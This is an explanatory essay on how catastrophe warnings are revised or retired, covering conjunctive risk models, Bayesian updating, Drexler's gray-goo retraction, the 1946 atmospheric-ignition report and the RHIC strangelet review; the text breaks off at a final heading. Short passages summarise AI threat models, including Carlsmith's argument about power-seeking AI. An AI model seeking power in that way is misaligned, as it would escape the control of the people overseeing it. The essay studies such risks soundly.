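# How speculative catastrophe scenarios are revised or retired by their own advocates

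## What does it mean to revise or retire a catastrophe scenario?

Scientists and campaigners sometimes warn of a catastrophe that has never happened, and some of them later revise the warning by lowering or otherwise changing it, or retire it by taking it back. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), the engineer K. Eric Drexler publicly disowned "gray goo", the scenario of runaway self-replicating machines that his own writing had made famous. Researchers who had raised the alarm about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war, lowered their estimates in the 1980s, and some of them raised the estimates again in the 2000s. Advocates revised both scenarios but retired only gray goo.

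A *catastrophe scenario* describes a chain of events leading to very large harm that has not yet occurred. Each step is a *link*, with its own probability given the steps before it. An *advocate* is a person or group that originated a scenario or publicly argued that people should take it seriously. A *threat model* is a scenario that specifies who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and under which conditions, precisely enough to guide precautions.

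Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, separates threat models that argue for their claims about the future from conditional ones, which assume them. Bales's own model, in which many smaller harms from AI compound into a catastrophe, is conditional. It assumes, among other things, that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change stays slow enough for people to follow. If either assumption fails, the model no longer applies, even though nobody has refuted it. Many warnings about AI don't include a threat model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) found a "notable lack of concrete, step-by-step processes" leading from current systems to catastrophe. A warning without stated steps is hard to revise because it makes no specific claims to check against evidence.

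A *revision* is a change that advocates make, upward or downward, in one of five things. Take an invented scenario in which attackers disable a power grid, a continent goes without electricity for months, and millions of people die. Its advocates might change:

- its probability, if the attack turns out to be harder than they thought;
- its size, if they had overlooked how many hospitals and waterworks have generators;
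- its timing, if the necessary tools are twenty years away and not five;
- its mechanism, if the weak point is the software that balances supply and demand, and not the transformers;
- its scope, if only grids of a certain design can fail in this way.

The five can change independently and in opposite directions. If advocates halve a scenario's probability but triple its estimated death toll, the expected harm (probability times death toll) rises by half.

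*Retirement* means that advocates stop using the scenario as a guide to action and say so. An advocate who just stops mentioning the scenario has not retired it, and people who still rely on the old warning cannot know that its author no longer does. Advocates can retire a scenario they still consider possible if they think it should no longer influence decisions.

### A scenario as a chain of probabilities

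If a catastrophe needs every link in a chain to hold, its probability by that route is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(route) = P(L1) × P(L2 given L1) × P(L3 given L1 and L2) × P(L4 given L1, L2 and L3)

In the blackout scenario, suppose the probability is 0.5 that attackers obtain a tool able to disable grid equipment, 0.4 that they use it, 0.3 that the failure spreads across the continent, and 0.2 that repairs take long enough for millions to die. Multiplying these gives this route a probability of 1.2%. Now suppose engineers test the grid and find that its regions disconnect from one another automatically, which lowers the third probability from 0.3 to 0.03. The probability of the whole route also falls tenfold, to 0.12%.

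But a severe solar storm could also cause a blackout. Suppose there is a 0.025 chance that one burns out transformers across the continent, and the same 0.2 chance that repairs take too long. This second route to catastrophe has a probability of 0.5%, and the engineers' test did not cover it.

| Evidence | Attack route | Storm route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Spread of the failure is ten times less likely | 0.12% | 0.5% | 0.62% |
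| Slow repair is ten times less likely | 0.12% | 0.05% | 0.17% |

(Adding the routes ignores the small chance that both happen.) The test makes the total only about 2.7 times lower, even though it nearly eliminates the route that contributed most. Refuting one route therefore doesn't necessarily retire the concern. A stockpile of spare transformers would reduce the total tenfold because it would weaken the link both routes share. To judge how much a piece of evidence matters, we need to know how much of the total probability depends on the link it concerns.

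In a *conjunctive* model, several conditions must all hold, so the total probability is at most that of the least likely condition. In a *disjunctive* model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the total is at least that of the most likely one. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that real disasters usually mix the two, as the blackout does. The choice of model often corresponds to how alarmed the author is. Kaj Sotala, for instance, stresses that advanced AI could go wrong in many separate ways.

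The best-known conjunctive treatment of AI risk is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that capable, planning, strategically aware AI systems become feasible to build by 2070. Given that, the chance of strong incentives to build them was 80%, and given both, the chance that safe versions prove much harder to make than unsafe but attractive ones was 40%. Multiplying these three gives about 21%, and further premises lower the figure. Carlsmith called such estimates lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen without all the premises being true, but also wrote that learning that one premise was false would make him a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century. Carlsmith thought that most of the near-term danger came from this one scenario, whereas someone who thinks that most of it comes from elsewhere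 could accept the same refutation and remain almost as worried.

Some people distrust the method of multiplying probabilities across stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, calls its misuse the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Once Trump had cleared four, the same reasoning implied 25%, while prediction markets stood at 74%. Yudkowsky argues that people forget to update the probabilities of later stages on the success of earlier ones, overlook other routes to the outcome, and avoid assigning high probabilities, so adding stages can push any total toward zero. He cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work as a worse case. Kaufman replied that the estimate did use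 conditional probabilities and left out other routes because one was far likelier than the rest. Carlsmith adds that compressing an argument into few premises can hide how much must be true for it to hold.

Kaufman and Carlsmith seem right that these are faults of particular estimates and not of multiplication. But the worry about updating does apply to revisions, including the one above. The calculation lowered the probability of the third link and left the fourth at 0.2. Yet an attack that spread despite automatic disconnection would be unusually severe, which would make slow repair more likely. If the fourth link rises to 0.4, the route's probability is 0.24%, twice the figure in the table. Disjunctive models have the opposite fault. Advocates can always think of more routes, and twenty independent ones at a modest-sounding 1% each give a combined probability of 18%.

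A revised probability may also be unreliable. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. When the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the calculated risk, the calculation alone cannot support the conclusion.

### How much should a piece of evidence move anyone?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the step. In its odds form it reads:

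odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* defines the likelihood ratio as the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's confidence in either hypothesis. Lowering the third link from 0.3 (odds of 3 to 7) to 0.03 (odds of 3 to 97) requires a likelihood ratio of about 1/14. The engineers' result must therefore be about fourteen times more probable if failures stay local than if they spread, which is a demanding requirement but one that a well-designed experiment can meet.

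The rule compares only hypotheses that somebody has formulated. Evidence can eliminate every route on the list and still leave one that nobody has thought of.

The absence of the catastrophe is usually much weaker evidence than an experiment. Suppose one group puts the yearly chance of the blackout at 1%, another puts it at zero, and thirty years pass without one. The probability of that is 0.99 to the thirtieth power, or 0.74, if the worried group is right, and 1 if the other group is, so the likelihood ratio is 0.74. An onlooker who began at even odds should now think the worried group has about a 43% chance of being right. It would take about 260 years without a blackout to match the evidence from the engineers' single test. The evidence is this weak only because the claimed yearly chance is so low. If the advocates had claimed 10% a year, thirty years without a blackout would have had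 a probability of about 4%, which would be strong evidence against their claim.

A quiet period is even weaker evidence against a scenario if the warning itself helped to bring it about. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that comes true because it changes behavior, as Biggs (2011) recounts in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. A *self-defeating warning* instead prompts the action that keeps it from coming true. For example, a grim epidemic forecast persuades people to stay at home, the epidemic shrinks, and some of them then ask why they had to stay at home. Suppose that, if the danger is real, the blackout has a 60% chance of happening within a decade when nobody acts, and a 3% chance when operators heed the warning. Without precautions, a real danger would leave a 40% chance of a quiet decade, so a quiet decade is decent evidence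 against the danger. With precautions, that chance is 97%, so a quiet decade is almost no help in deciding between critics who call the warning a false alarm and advocates who take credit for preventing a disaster.

Better evidence comes from places that ignored the warning, or from a *natural experiment*, an unplanned event that tests part of a scenario. A regional equipment failure would directly test the third link, since it would either spread or stop at the border.

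### When is a revision ad hoc?

Advocates whose forecast fails can nearly always adjust the scenario to fit. Sometimes that is learning and sometimes it is evasion, and the most useful account of the difference comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Karl Popper had proposed that a theory is scientific if its supporters will say in advance what observation would refute it. Lakatos thought this too strict, because good scientists keep theories that conflict with some of the facts, and are often right to. Copernicus's astronomy implied that the nearer stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves. For nearly three centuries no one saw the shift, and then in 1838 better telescopes found it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) relates. (In Bayesian terms the missing shift was weak evidence, since instruments of the time would have missed it either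 way.)

Lakatos therefore judged whole *research programmes*, which are series of theories that share a hard core of central claims. A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and scientists alter these assumptions when a prediction fails. A programme is progressive if each alteration leads to new predictions and some of them come true. It is degenerating if the alterations lead to no new predictions, or if the new predictions keep turning out false. *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973) contrasts Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict a comet's return seventy-two years ahead, with Marxists, who always explained revolutions after they had broken out in countries where the theory had not predicted them.

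An *ad hoc revision* is a change that protects a claim from contrary evidence without adding any new prediction that can be checked. Suppose advocates predicted an attack on the grid within five years and none came. "The attackers are biding their time" explains the lack of an attack, however long it lasts. "The attackers lack one component, and break-ins at control rooms will rise once it is on sale" also explains it, but can turn out to be wrong. The same standard applies to the claim that a warning prevented the catastrophe it predicted, which is testable if it implies trouble wherever nobody took precautions. Skeptics can be ad hoc too, if they respond to each confirmed link in a scenario with a new reason why the next one will fail.

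Astronomers could test a prediction by waiting for the comet, but nobody wants to confirm a catastrophe scenario by waiting for the catastrophe itself. The new predictions therefore have to concern earlier steps in the scenario, near misses and experiments. Lakatos held that a degenerating programme can recover, and that sticking with one is not dishonest as long as its record is kept public. Waiting for a recovery does little harm in astronomy, but it does more when a scenario is influencing spending and law in the meantime. Advocates may then have good reason to retire the scenario as a guide to action while a few researchers go on studying it.

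### Which cases come to light

The cases below are gray goo, the ignition of the atmosphere by a nuclear explosion, recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research, nuclear winter, the highest climate emissions scenario and several arguments about AI. They were chosen because each now has a public record of who raised the concern and what later became of it, although physicists first discussed the ignition of the atmosphere in secret, inside the wartime bomb project. Choosing cases by their records biases the selection in at least two ways.

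Most known revisions are ones that somebody announced. Advocates who lost confidence and moved on to other subjects leave little trace, as do those who privately grew more worried. The known cases therefore make advocates look more candid than they probably are. People who stop believing in a danger also tend to stop working on it, so those left to assess it mostly still believe in it. Carlsmith concedes something close to this, writing that the people Carlsmith talks to most about AI risk are "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it.

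The definition of a catastrophe scenario also biases the list, because it covers only harm that has not occurred and so excludes warnings that came true. The list includes Drexler but not the virologists who warned of a respiratory pandemic in the years before 2020. If a scenario had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it. The list therefore overrepresents warnings that proved exaggerated, premature or successful in preventing the harm. Counting how many of these cases ended in a downward revision would not show how often such warnings are wrong. The cases are better evidence of how advocates change their minds, when they do, and of which kinds of findings have persuaded them.

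## Why did Eric Drexler withdraw the gray goo scenario?

Drexler withdrew the gray goo scenario in June 2004, eighteen years after publishing it. He had given up the kind of machine it depended on twelve years earlier, after finding a better design on paper, and by 2004 the old design had become an embarrassment. Nobody had built the machine, so no accident or experiment prompted the withdrawal.

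### Sixty-nine billion in ten hours

*Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced many readers to nanotechnology, by which Drexler meant building things with atomic precision, a few atoms at a time. Its central device was the assembler, a robot arm about a hundred atoms long that would bond molecules into place as it read instructions from a tape. An assembler could build other assemblers. Adding a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer would make it a replicator, a machine smaller than a cell that could copy all its own parts.

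Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint the calculation that made the idea alarming. Drexler assumed a replicator of a billion atoms that handles a million atoms per second, so it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions. In ten hours the original machine could make only 36 copies by itself, but if every copy also replicates, the population doubles 36 times and reaches about 69 billion. At that rate, the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh all life on Earth after about 30 hours.

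The replicator in Drexler's calculation floats in a bottle of chemicals that supplies ready-made parts and fuel. Outside the bottle, it would have to take apart wood, leaves and flesh, extract enough energy to build with, find each element in the right proportion, shed its waste heat and move to new material. The calculation leaves out these requirements and gives only the rate of growth without limits. Bacteria that double every fifteen or twenty minutes have never buried the planet, because their growth is limited too.

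Drexler argued that replicators might succeed where bacteria fail because engineers could make them tougher and able to eat anything. He warned that such machines could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days" and concluded that humanity must avoid certain kinds of accidents with them. According to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, his book included only two paragraphs and a footnote on the subject, but the magazine *Omni* covered it the same year.

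### How fast could machines eat the biosphere?

Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, published the first systematic estimate of the gray goo scenario in 2000, fourteen years after Drexler described it. His paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, renamed the scenario "global ecophagy", the eating of the world's ecosystems. Freitas began with a machine of 70 million atoms that could copy itself in 100 seconds, which made it more dangerous than Drexler's. He calculated that its descendants would consume the biosphere in about two hours if nothing else limited them, then took other limits into account.

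| Limit | Effect on the machines | What would get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Drifting on the wind from one release point, they need about a month to spread worldwide | A million release points, which cut the time to 40 minutes |
| Raw material | Existing designs use so much sulfur that copying could take up to 41 times longer | A design that needs less sulfur |
| Heat | Consuming the biosphere takes about 20 months if the Earth is to warm by no more than 4°C | Far less wasteful chemistry, for which no design existed |

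The heat limit is the hardest to escape. Freitas assumed that the machines would give off about 100 megajoules for every kilogram they built, roughly five times the energy stored in a kilogram of wood. Converting the whole biosphere, some 5 × 10^15 kg, would therefore release about 5 × 10^23 joules. The Earth sheds heat by radiating it into space, and it must warm up to radiate more. In Freitas's simplified model, a surface 4°C warmer than normal radiates roughly an extra 10^16 watts. Shedding the heat at that rate would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months. Faster machines would heat the planet more, and satellites could spot them sooner. At the extreme, they would boil the water in the plants and animals they were consuming.

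This result depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory waste a thousandth as much energy, so that the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. Freitas thought that unlikely for early machines, since natural enzymes, after eons of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they fix.

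Freitas claimed that defenders would have time to act if somebody was watching and had suitable defenses ready. Even with the pessimistic figure, he had not shown that gray goo was impossible, so he asked for continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface, research on countermeasures and an immediate moratorium on building free-roaming artificial replicators.

The analysis also added new dangers to the list, including "gray dust", airborne machines that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. In the worst case, they would go from blocking 1% of sunlight, when instruments might first detect them, to blocking all of it in about three and a half hours. But Freitas judged machines able to eat the biosphere "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because building them would take long and deliberate effort.

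### The factory that replaced the assembler

By then Drexler had been working with a different design for eight years. *Nanosystems* (1992) described a factory instead of a swarm. In the factory, tiny fixed arms join molecules into small blocks, larger machines join those blocks into bigger ones, and so on until the product is finished. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's example of a car that robots assemble from a thousand pieces, each of which smaller robots assemble from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on. He says only ten levels separate the car from its molecules.

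Drexler got the idea of the swarm from biology. His first article on the subject, in 1981, took as its model the machinery of living cells, which reproduce. *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986, explains that manufacturing with tiny self-copying machines turned out to be "needlessly inefficient and complicated". Each free-floating machine would have to carry its own instructions, computer and chemical plant, whereas the arms in a factory can share them.

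The factory design still allowed exponential growth. According to Freitas, Drexler calculated that a system of this kind could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, the same time as the 1986 replicator. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, which Chris Phoenix published in October 2003, sets out to show that such a factory could build another like itself. But the factory would need someone to supply it with power, instructions and refined chemicals, so it could not copy itself in a forest.

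Phoenix, who was research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Drexler based their paper "Safe exponential manufacturing" (June 2004) on that difference. They began with why anyone had wanted self-replicating machines. One assembler is far too small to make anything useful, so a manufacturer needs enormous numbers of them, and self-copying is a cheap way to get them. But a factory that can expand its own capacity meets the same need, just as people have always used tools to make more and better tools, so independent machines don't need to replicate.

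In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler also argued that a nanofactory was unlikely to turn into gray goo by accident. An arm removed from it would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket, and the whole factory would be about as mobile as a desktop printer. It could not feed on natural materials or change through small mutations as organisms do. Developers would not pass through a dangerous stage on the way to the first factory either, because the machines they built before it would be tools that cannot operate alone.

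Anyone who wanted to build a runaway replicator would have to add the missing abilities on purpose. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the Institute of Physics' announcement of the paper, the machine would need complete instructions for copying itself, equipment for turning living matter into parts, a means of moving around and no built-in limits. Turning living matter into parts is a formidable problem by itself. The University of Toronto Magazine, reporting on the paper, illustrated this problem with the chemical difference between a dandelion and a lion.

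Phoenix and Drexler still thought that someone could build a runaway replicator "with great difficulty and little incentive", and they wanted governments to prohibit it. They considered non-replicating weapons the greater danger, since these would be easier to make and more likely to attract money. A nation with nanofactories could produce such weapons in unprecedented quantities, and its rivals would feel pressure to do the same.

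The argument is strongest against accidental gray goo. Its appeal to incentives works well for companies, which want products, but less well for someone who wants destruction and doesn't care about efficiency. Such a person could plausibly find easier weapons, but that only ranks the two dangers and doesn't show how large either is. The paper retired only the accidental scenario. It gave deliberate release a lower priority but still asked for a ban, which would be pointless if deliberate release were impossible.

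### Four years of bad publicity

For most of the 1990s few people outside the field cared which design Drexler preferred. That changed in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published a long and gloomy essay about new technologies in Wired (2000). Joy had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and remembered mainly its promises. Physicists had then persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might never work. In 1999 one of them reported that electronic circuits made of single molecules were now practical, and Joy reread the book, found the warnings and decided that assemblers were likely within twenty years. (Molecular circuits are not assemblers, so this was quite a leap.)

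Joy, a critic, quoted Drexler's passage about replicators and added that gray goo "could stem from a simple laboratory accident". Freitas, a specialist, cited Joy's essay in his paper but printed Joy's sentence as though Drexler had written it.

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about swarms of tiny evolving robots that attack people, followed in 2002. In 2003 the Prince of Wales voiced concern about nanotechnology, and newspapers ran "banner headlines" about robots turning the planet into goo, according to a member of the Royal Society's nanotechnology working group writing in Physics World.

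Drexler was losing standing among scientists. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, argued in 2001 that putting every atom in its place would require impossible "magic fingers". According to the Foresight Institute, which was not a neutral source, Drexler objected in an open letter in April 2003 that no proposal had ever relied on such fingers, and Smalley then conceded that something like enzymes could do precise chemistry.

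Drexler and Smalley argued in print in December 2003, in an exchange published in *Chemical & Engineering News* as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). According to the account in The New Atlantis (2004), which favors Drexler, they talked past each other until Smalley accused Drexler of inventing a monster that had "scared our children".

Money was also at stake. Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law authorizing about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. Most of the scientists who stood to benefit worked on new materials and fine particles and did not need assemblers. The gray goo scenario threatened their funding, and the easiest response was to call Drexler's ideas fantasy, as the industry lobbyist Mark Modzelewski did. The New Atlantis objected that nobody had sustained a scientific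 case against those ideas since 1992, though that does not show that they would work.

In Britain, many participants in a 2003 workshop, described in the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The Royal Society's full report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), appeared on July 29, seven weeks after Drexler's withdrawal. It described self-replicating machines as too far in the future to concern regulators and instead recommended research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles.

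### Evidence or embarrassment?

Drexler's explanation is technical. He wrote in June 2004 that studies of molecular manufacturing had begun discarding small self-replicating systems "more than a decade ago". The dates support this. *Nanosystems* came out eight years before Joy's essay, so the controversy cannot have caused the change of design. The change was not an ad hoc revision, because it was made for efficiency before anyone demanded that he withdraw the scenario.

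The technical explanation does not account for the announcement's timing, though. Nothing discovered in 2004 made replicators less necessary than they had been in 1992. Phoenix and Treder had already argued in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003) that a large, self-contained factory would avoid the danger of tiny systems running out of control. The abstract of the 2004 paper presents the review as warranted "in the light of controversy" over runaway replication.

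Drexler also had a research program to defend. If Smalley was right that assemblers could not work, gray goo was impossible, but so was most of what Drexler had spent two decades proposing. The factory design let Drexler reject the gray goo scenario without giving up the technology. In 2004, Drexler complained that anxiety about being associated with goo had driven scientists to "false scientific denials of the original concepts".

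Still, if Drexler and Phoenix had cared only about reputation, they would probably have called gray goo impossible, as much of the Royal Society's workshop had. Instead, they said that physical law allowed it, asked for a ban and pointed to an arms race they considered worse. Most likely, the engineering gave Drexler good grounds for withdrawing the scenario by 1992, and public embarrassment prompted him to say so in 2004.

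Nobody said so earlier because a design change does not look like a retraction. *Nanosystems* presented a better factory, and readers had to work out what that meant for two paragraphs in an older and more popular book. Insiders seem to have done so. *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, a reply to the *Wired* essay, describes how its writer was depressed for months by the thought of gray goo, until other enthusiasts in Silicon Valley found that designing it was harder than they had first imagined.

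The warning was also still useful. Drexler had put it in the book because he feared that readers dazzled by the benefits would ignore the risks. People at his institute also still worried about replicators. Freitas and Merkle report that its members discussed regulation throughout the 1990s and produced formal safety guidelines in 1999 and 2000. Manufacturers no longer needed replicators, but somebody might still build one. The institute's continued concern counts against the simplest version of the technical explanation, in which the danger disappeared with the old design.

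### Why the image survived

Drexler blamed the scenario's name for the attention it received, and wrote that it would have attracted less if it had been called "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". Drexler also regretted not describing desktop factories sooner, since a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet might have displaced the swarm in people's minds. That may be true, but a machine that stays on a desk gives novelists little to write about. Strategic competition between states, the danger that Drexler wanted people to discuss, was also hard to picture.

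The withdrawal kept the phrase in circulation because the Institute of Physics put "grey goo" in its headline. Reporters also had trouble with the message that gray goo was a remote danger and new weapons were a serious one. Drexler complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* reported the inventor of gray goo as saying there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology", and two sentences later as warning of powerful new weapons.

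Drexler's later account was less candid. When a journal article in 2008 again traced gray goo to the 1986 book, Drexler (2008), in *No gooey nonsense*, replied that the scenarios were "popular fantasies" that had grown out of "a few quite different statements". That is a fair description of how the book relates to *Prey* and to Joy's laboratory accident, but not of its passage about omnivorous machines turning the biosphere to dust, which Drexler had described four years earlier as his own worst-case scenario. In January 2015, according to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2015), a funder looking into the field, Drexler was still explaining that the machines in *Engines of Creation* differed from those in *Nanosystems*.

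## Can a calculation alone retire a scenario?

Freitas's estimate for gray goo depended on how fast the Earth sheds heat. More than fifty years earlier, American physicists had used similar reasoning to check whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller raised that question in 1942 and later co-wrote the report that answered it. In 1999 another physicist, Frank Wilczek, mentioned in print that a new particle collider might conceivably make something dangerous, and within months he co-wrote the review that dismissed the danger. Both analyses convinced their authors, but it is harder to say how far they should convince anyone else.

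### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 Teller was one of about eight physicists discussing bomb design at Berkeley. He was already interested in a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion would heat hydrogen until its nuclei fused and released more energy. Most of the air is nitrogen, whose nuclei can also fuse. This raised the question of whether a fission bomb could start a reaction in the nitrogen that would heat the surrounding air, set off more fusion and spread around the world. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) report in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that J. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel by train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory.

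Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, was skeptical from the start. Nitrogen nuclei carry a strong positive charge, so they repel one another and must collide very fast to fuse. In a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*), Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller was soon convinced. Teller nevertheless had Emil Konopinski work through the problem in detail at Los Alamos. Bethe insisted that the matter was clear before the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945. LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, by which time several bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere.

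Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which the air loses energy as radiation. Fusion can spread through the air only if the gain exceeds the loss in each layer it reaches. The loss comes mainly from electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so their energy escapes.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They supposed that nuclei react whenever they touch, and that every reaction releases 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), about the maximum possible. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

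They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". It shrinks as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. That is a thin margin when life on Earth is at stake, since an error of 60% in either rate would erase it. But no bomb could heat the air to anywhere near that temperature; nuclear explosions heat it to only a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke. The hot region must also be large, or the fast particles from each reaction will escape before transferring their energy to the air. Heating a ball of air 57 meters in radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand metric tons of uranium or plutonium, while the Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. In a region that size, light would also collide with the hot electrons and carry off more energy, which the factor of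 1.6 doesn't include.

The report ends by conceding a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. It adds that even a fire that died out within a few hundred meters might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactivity. It also calls for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

LA-602 gives no probability of disaster. It shows that a fire cannot spread if certain assumptions hold, but it doesn't say how likely they are to fail, so a probability could not have come from it. The number people remember comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported in 1959 that Compton had let the test go ahead because the odds of disaster were slightly below three in a million. When Kent (2003) looked into this figure in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Bethe replied through a colleague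 that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

### The strangelet letter

In July 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start colliding gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light, *Scientific American* printed a letter about whether the collider might create a black hole. Wilczek's published reply dismissed black holes but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider would produce strangelets, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". The reply still led to a surge of media inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), and by the end of the month Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had asked four physicists for a report.

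Wilczek was one of the four, and the others were close to the subject too. Robert Jaffe had helped develop the theory of strange matter in 1984, and Jack Sandweiss had led a search for strangelets at an older Brookhaven accelerator, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008). The fourth was Wit Busza of MIT.

Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, and some theorists think it could be more stable than ordinary matter. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus, which would make the strangelet positive. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again, attract another nucleus, and so on until it had consumed the Earth. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless because it would repel nuclei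 and gather a shell of electrons, as an ordinary nucleus does.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues set out four conditions for catastrophe in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to come to rest, their preferred charge would have to be negative, and the collider would have to be able to make such a lump. The physicists considered the first two unlikely and knew of no plausible reason why the third or, especially, the fourth should be true.

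They could put a number on the fourth. A strangelet is cold and dense, whereas a collision is extremely hot, so making one there would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Earlier experiments suggested that each extra proton or neutron that sticks to a growing clump makes the result about 50 times rarer. Each strange quark makes it perhaps 5 times rarer again. A dangerous strangelet with the mass of 20 protons and one unit of negative charge would need 22 strange quarks. Nearly every collision makes a clump of two, so 18 more particles must join it:

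0.02^18 × 0.2^22 ≈ 10^-46

With about 2 × 10^11 collisions planned over ten years, the chance of making even one such strangelet is 2 × 10^-35. The reviewers considered this a generous overestimate. However, the calculation uses a model that physicists had devised for nuclei and their close relatives, and applies it to strange matter.

### What the Moon can prove

A second argument relied on a natural experiment, the bombardment of the Moon by cosmic rays. These include fast, heavy nuclei, which strike lunar rock directly because the Moon has no atmosphere. Over five billion years, iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei in the lunar surface about 10^28 times at the energies of Brookhaven's older accelerator, without turning the Moon into strange matter.

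The comparison with the collider isn't exact. A strangelet made by the collider's head-on beams might emerge almost at rest, while one made by a cosmic ray hitting a stationary target would keep moving and might break up before it could start growing. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the number of lunar collisions by a million, which left 10^22. If none of those caused a disaster, the chance per collision is probably below 10^-22, and the chance over the collider's lifetime is below 2 × 10^-11. But the bound depends on how closely the lunar collisions have to resemble Brookhaven's.

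| Lunar collisions that count | Number after the discount | Bound on the chance of disaster over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Iron nuclei at the older accelerator's energy | 10^22 | 2 × 10^-11 |
| Iron nuclei at the new collider's energy | 2 × 10^16 | 10^-5 |
| Nuclei about as heavy as gold, at the older energy | 10^17 | 2 × 10^-6 |
| Nuclei about as heavy as gold, at the new energy | 2 × 10^11 | 1 (no bound at all) |

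The reviewers favored the first row, because theory suggested that strangelets would be easier to make at lower energies and that iron was heavy enough to make them. The Moon's survival did not reassure anyone who insisted on Brookhaven's exact conditions. It also did not reassure anyone who supposed that strangelets appear only at rest between the colliding nuclei, because in that case none made on the Moon would survive.

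Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, whose separate study also covered a planned experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tried to avoid that problem. They considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where a slow strangelet could drift into a newly forming star and eventually destroy it in an explosion that would look like a supernova. From the rarity of supernovae, they derived a bound of 2 × 10^-8. But that argument fails if strangelets last long enough to do damage on Earth and then decay before they reach a star. Jaffe and colleagues called the assumptions behind both loopholes contrived, and pointed out that a loophole in a bound does not make dangerous strangelets more likely. They also admitted that observation alone provided no fully satisfactory limit, and based their case on theory.

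### Small compared with what?

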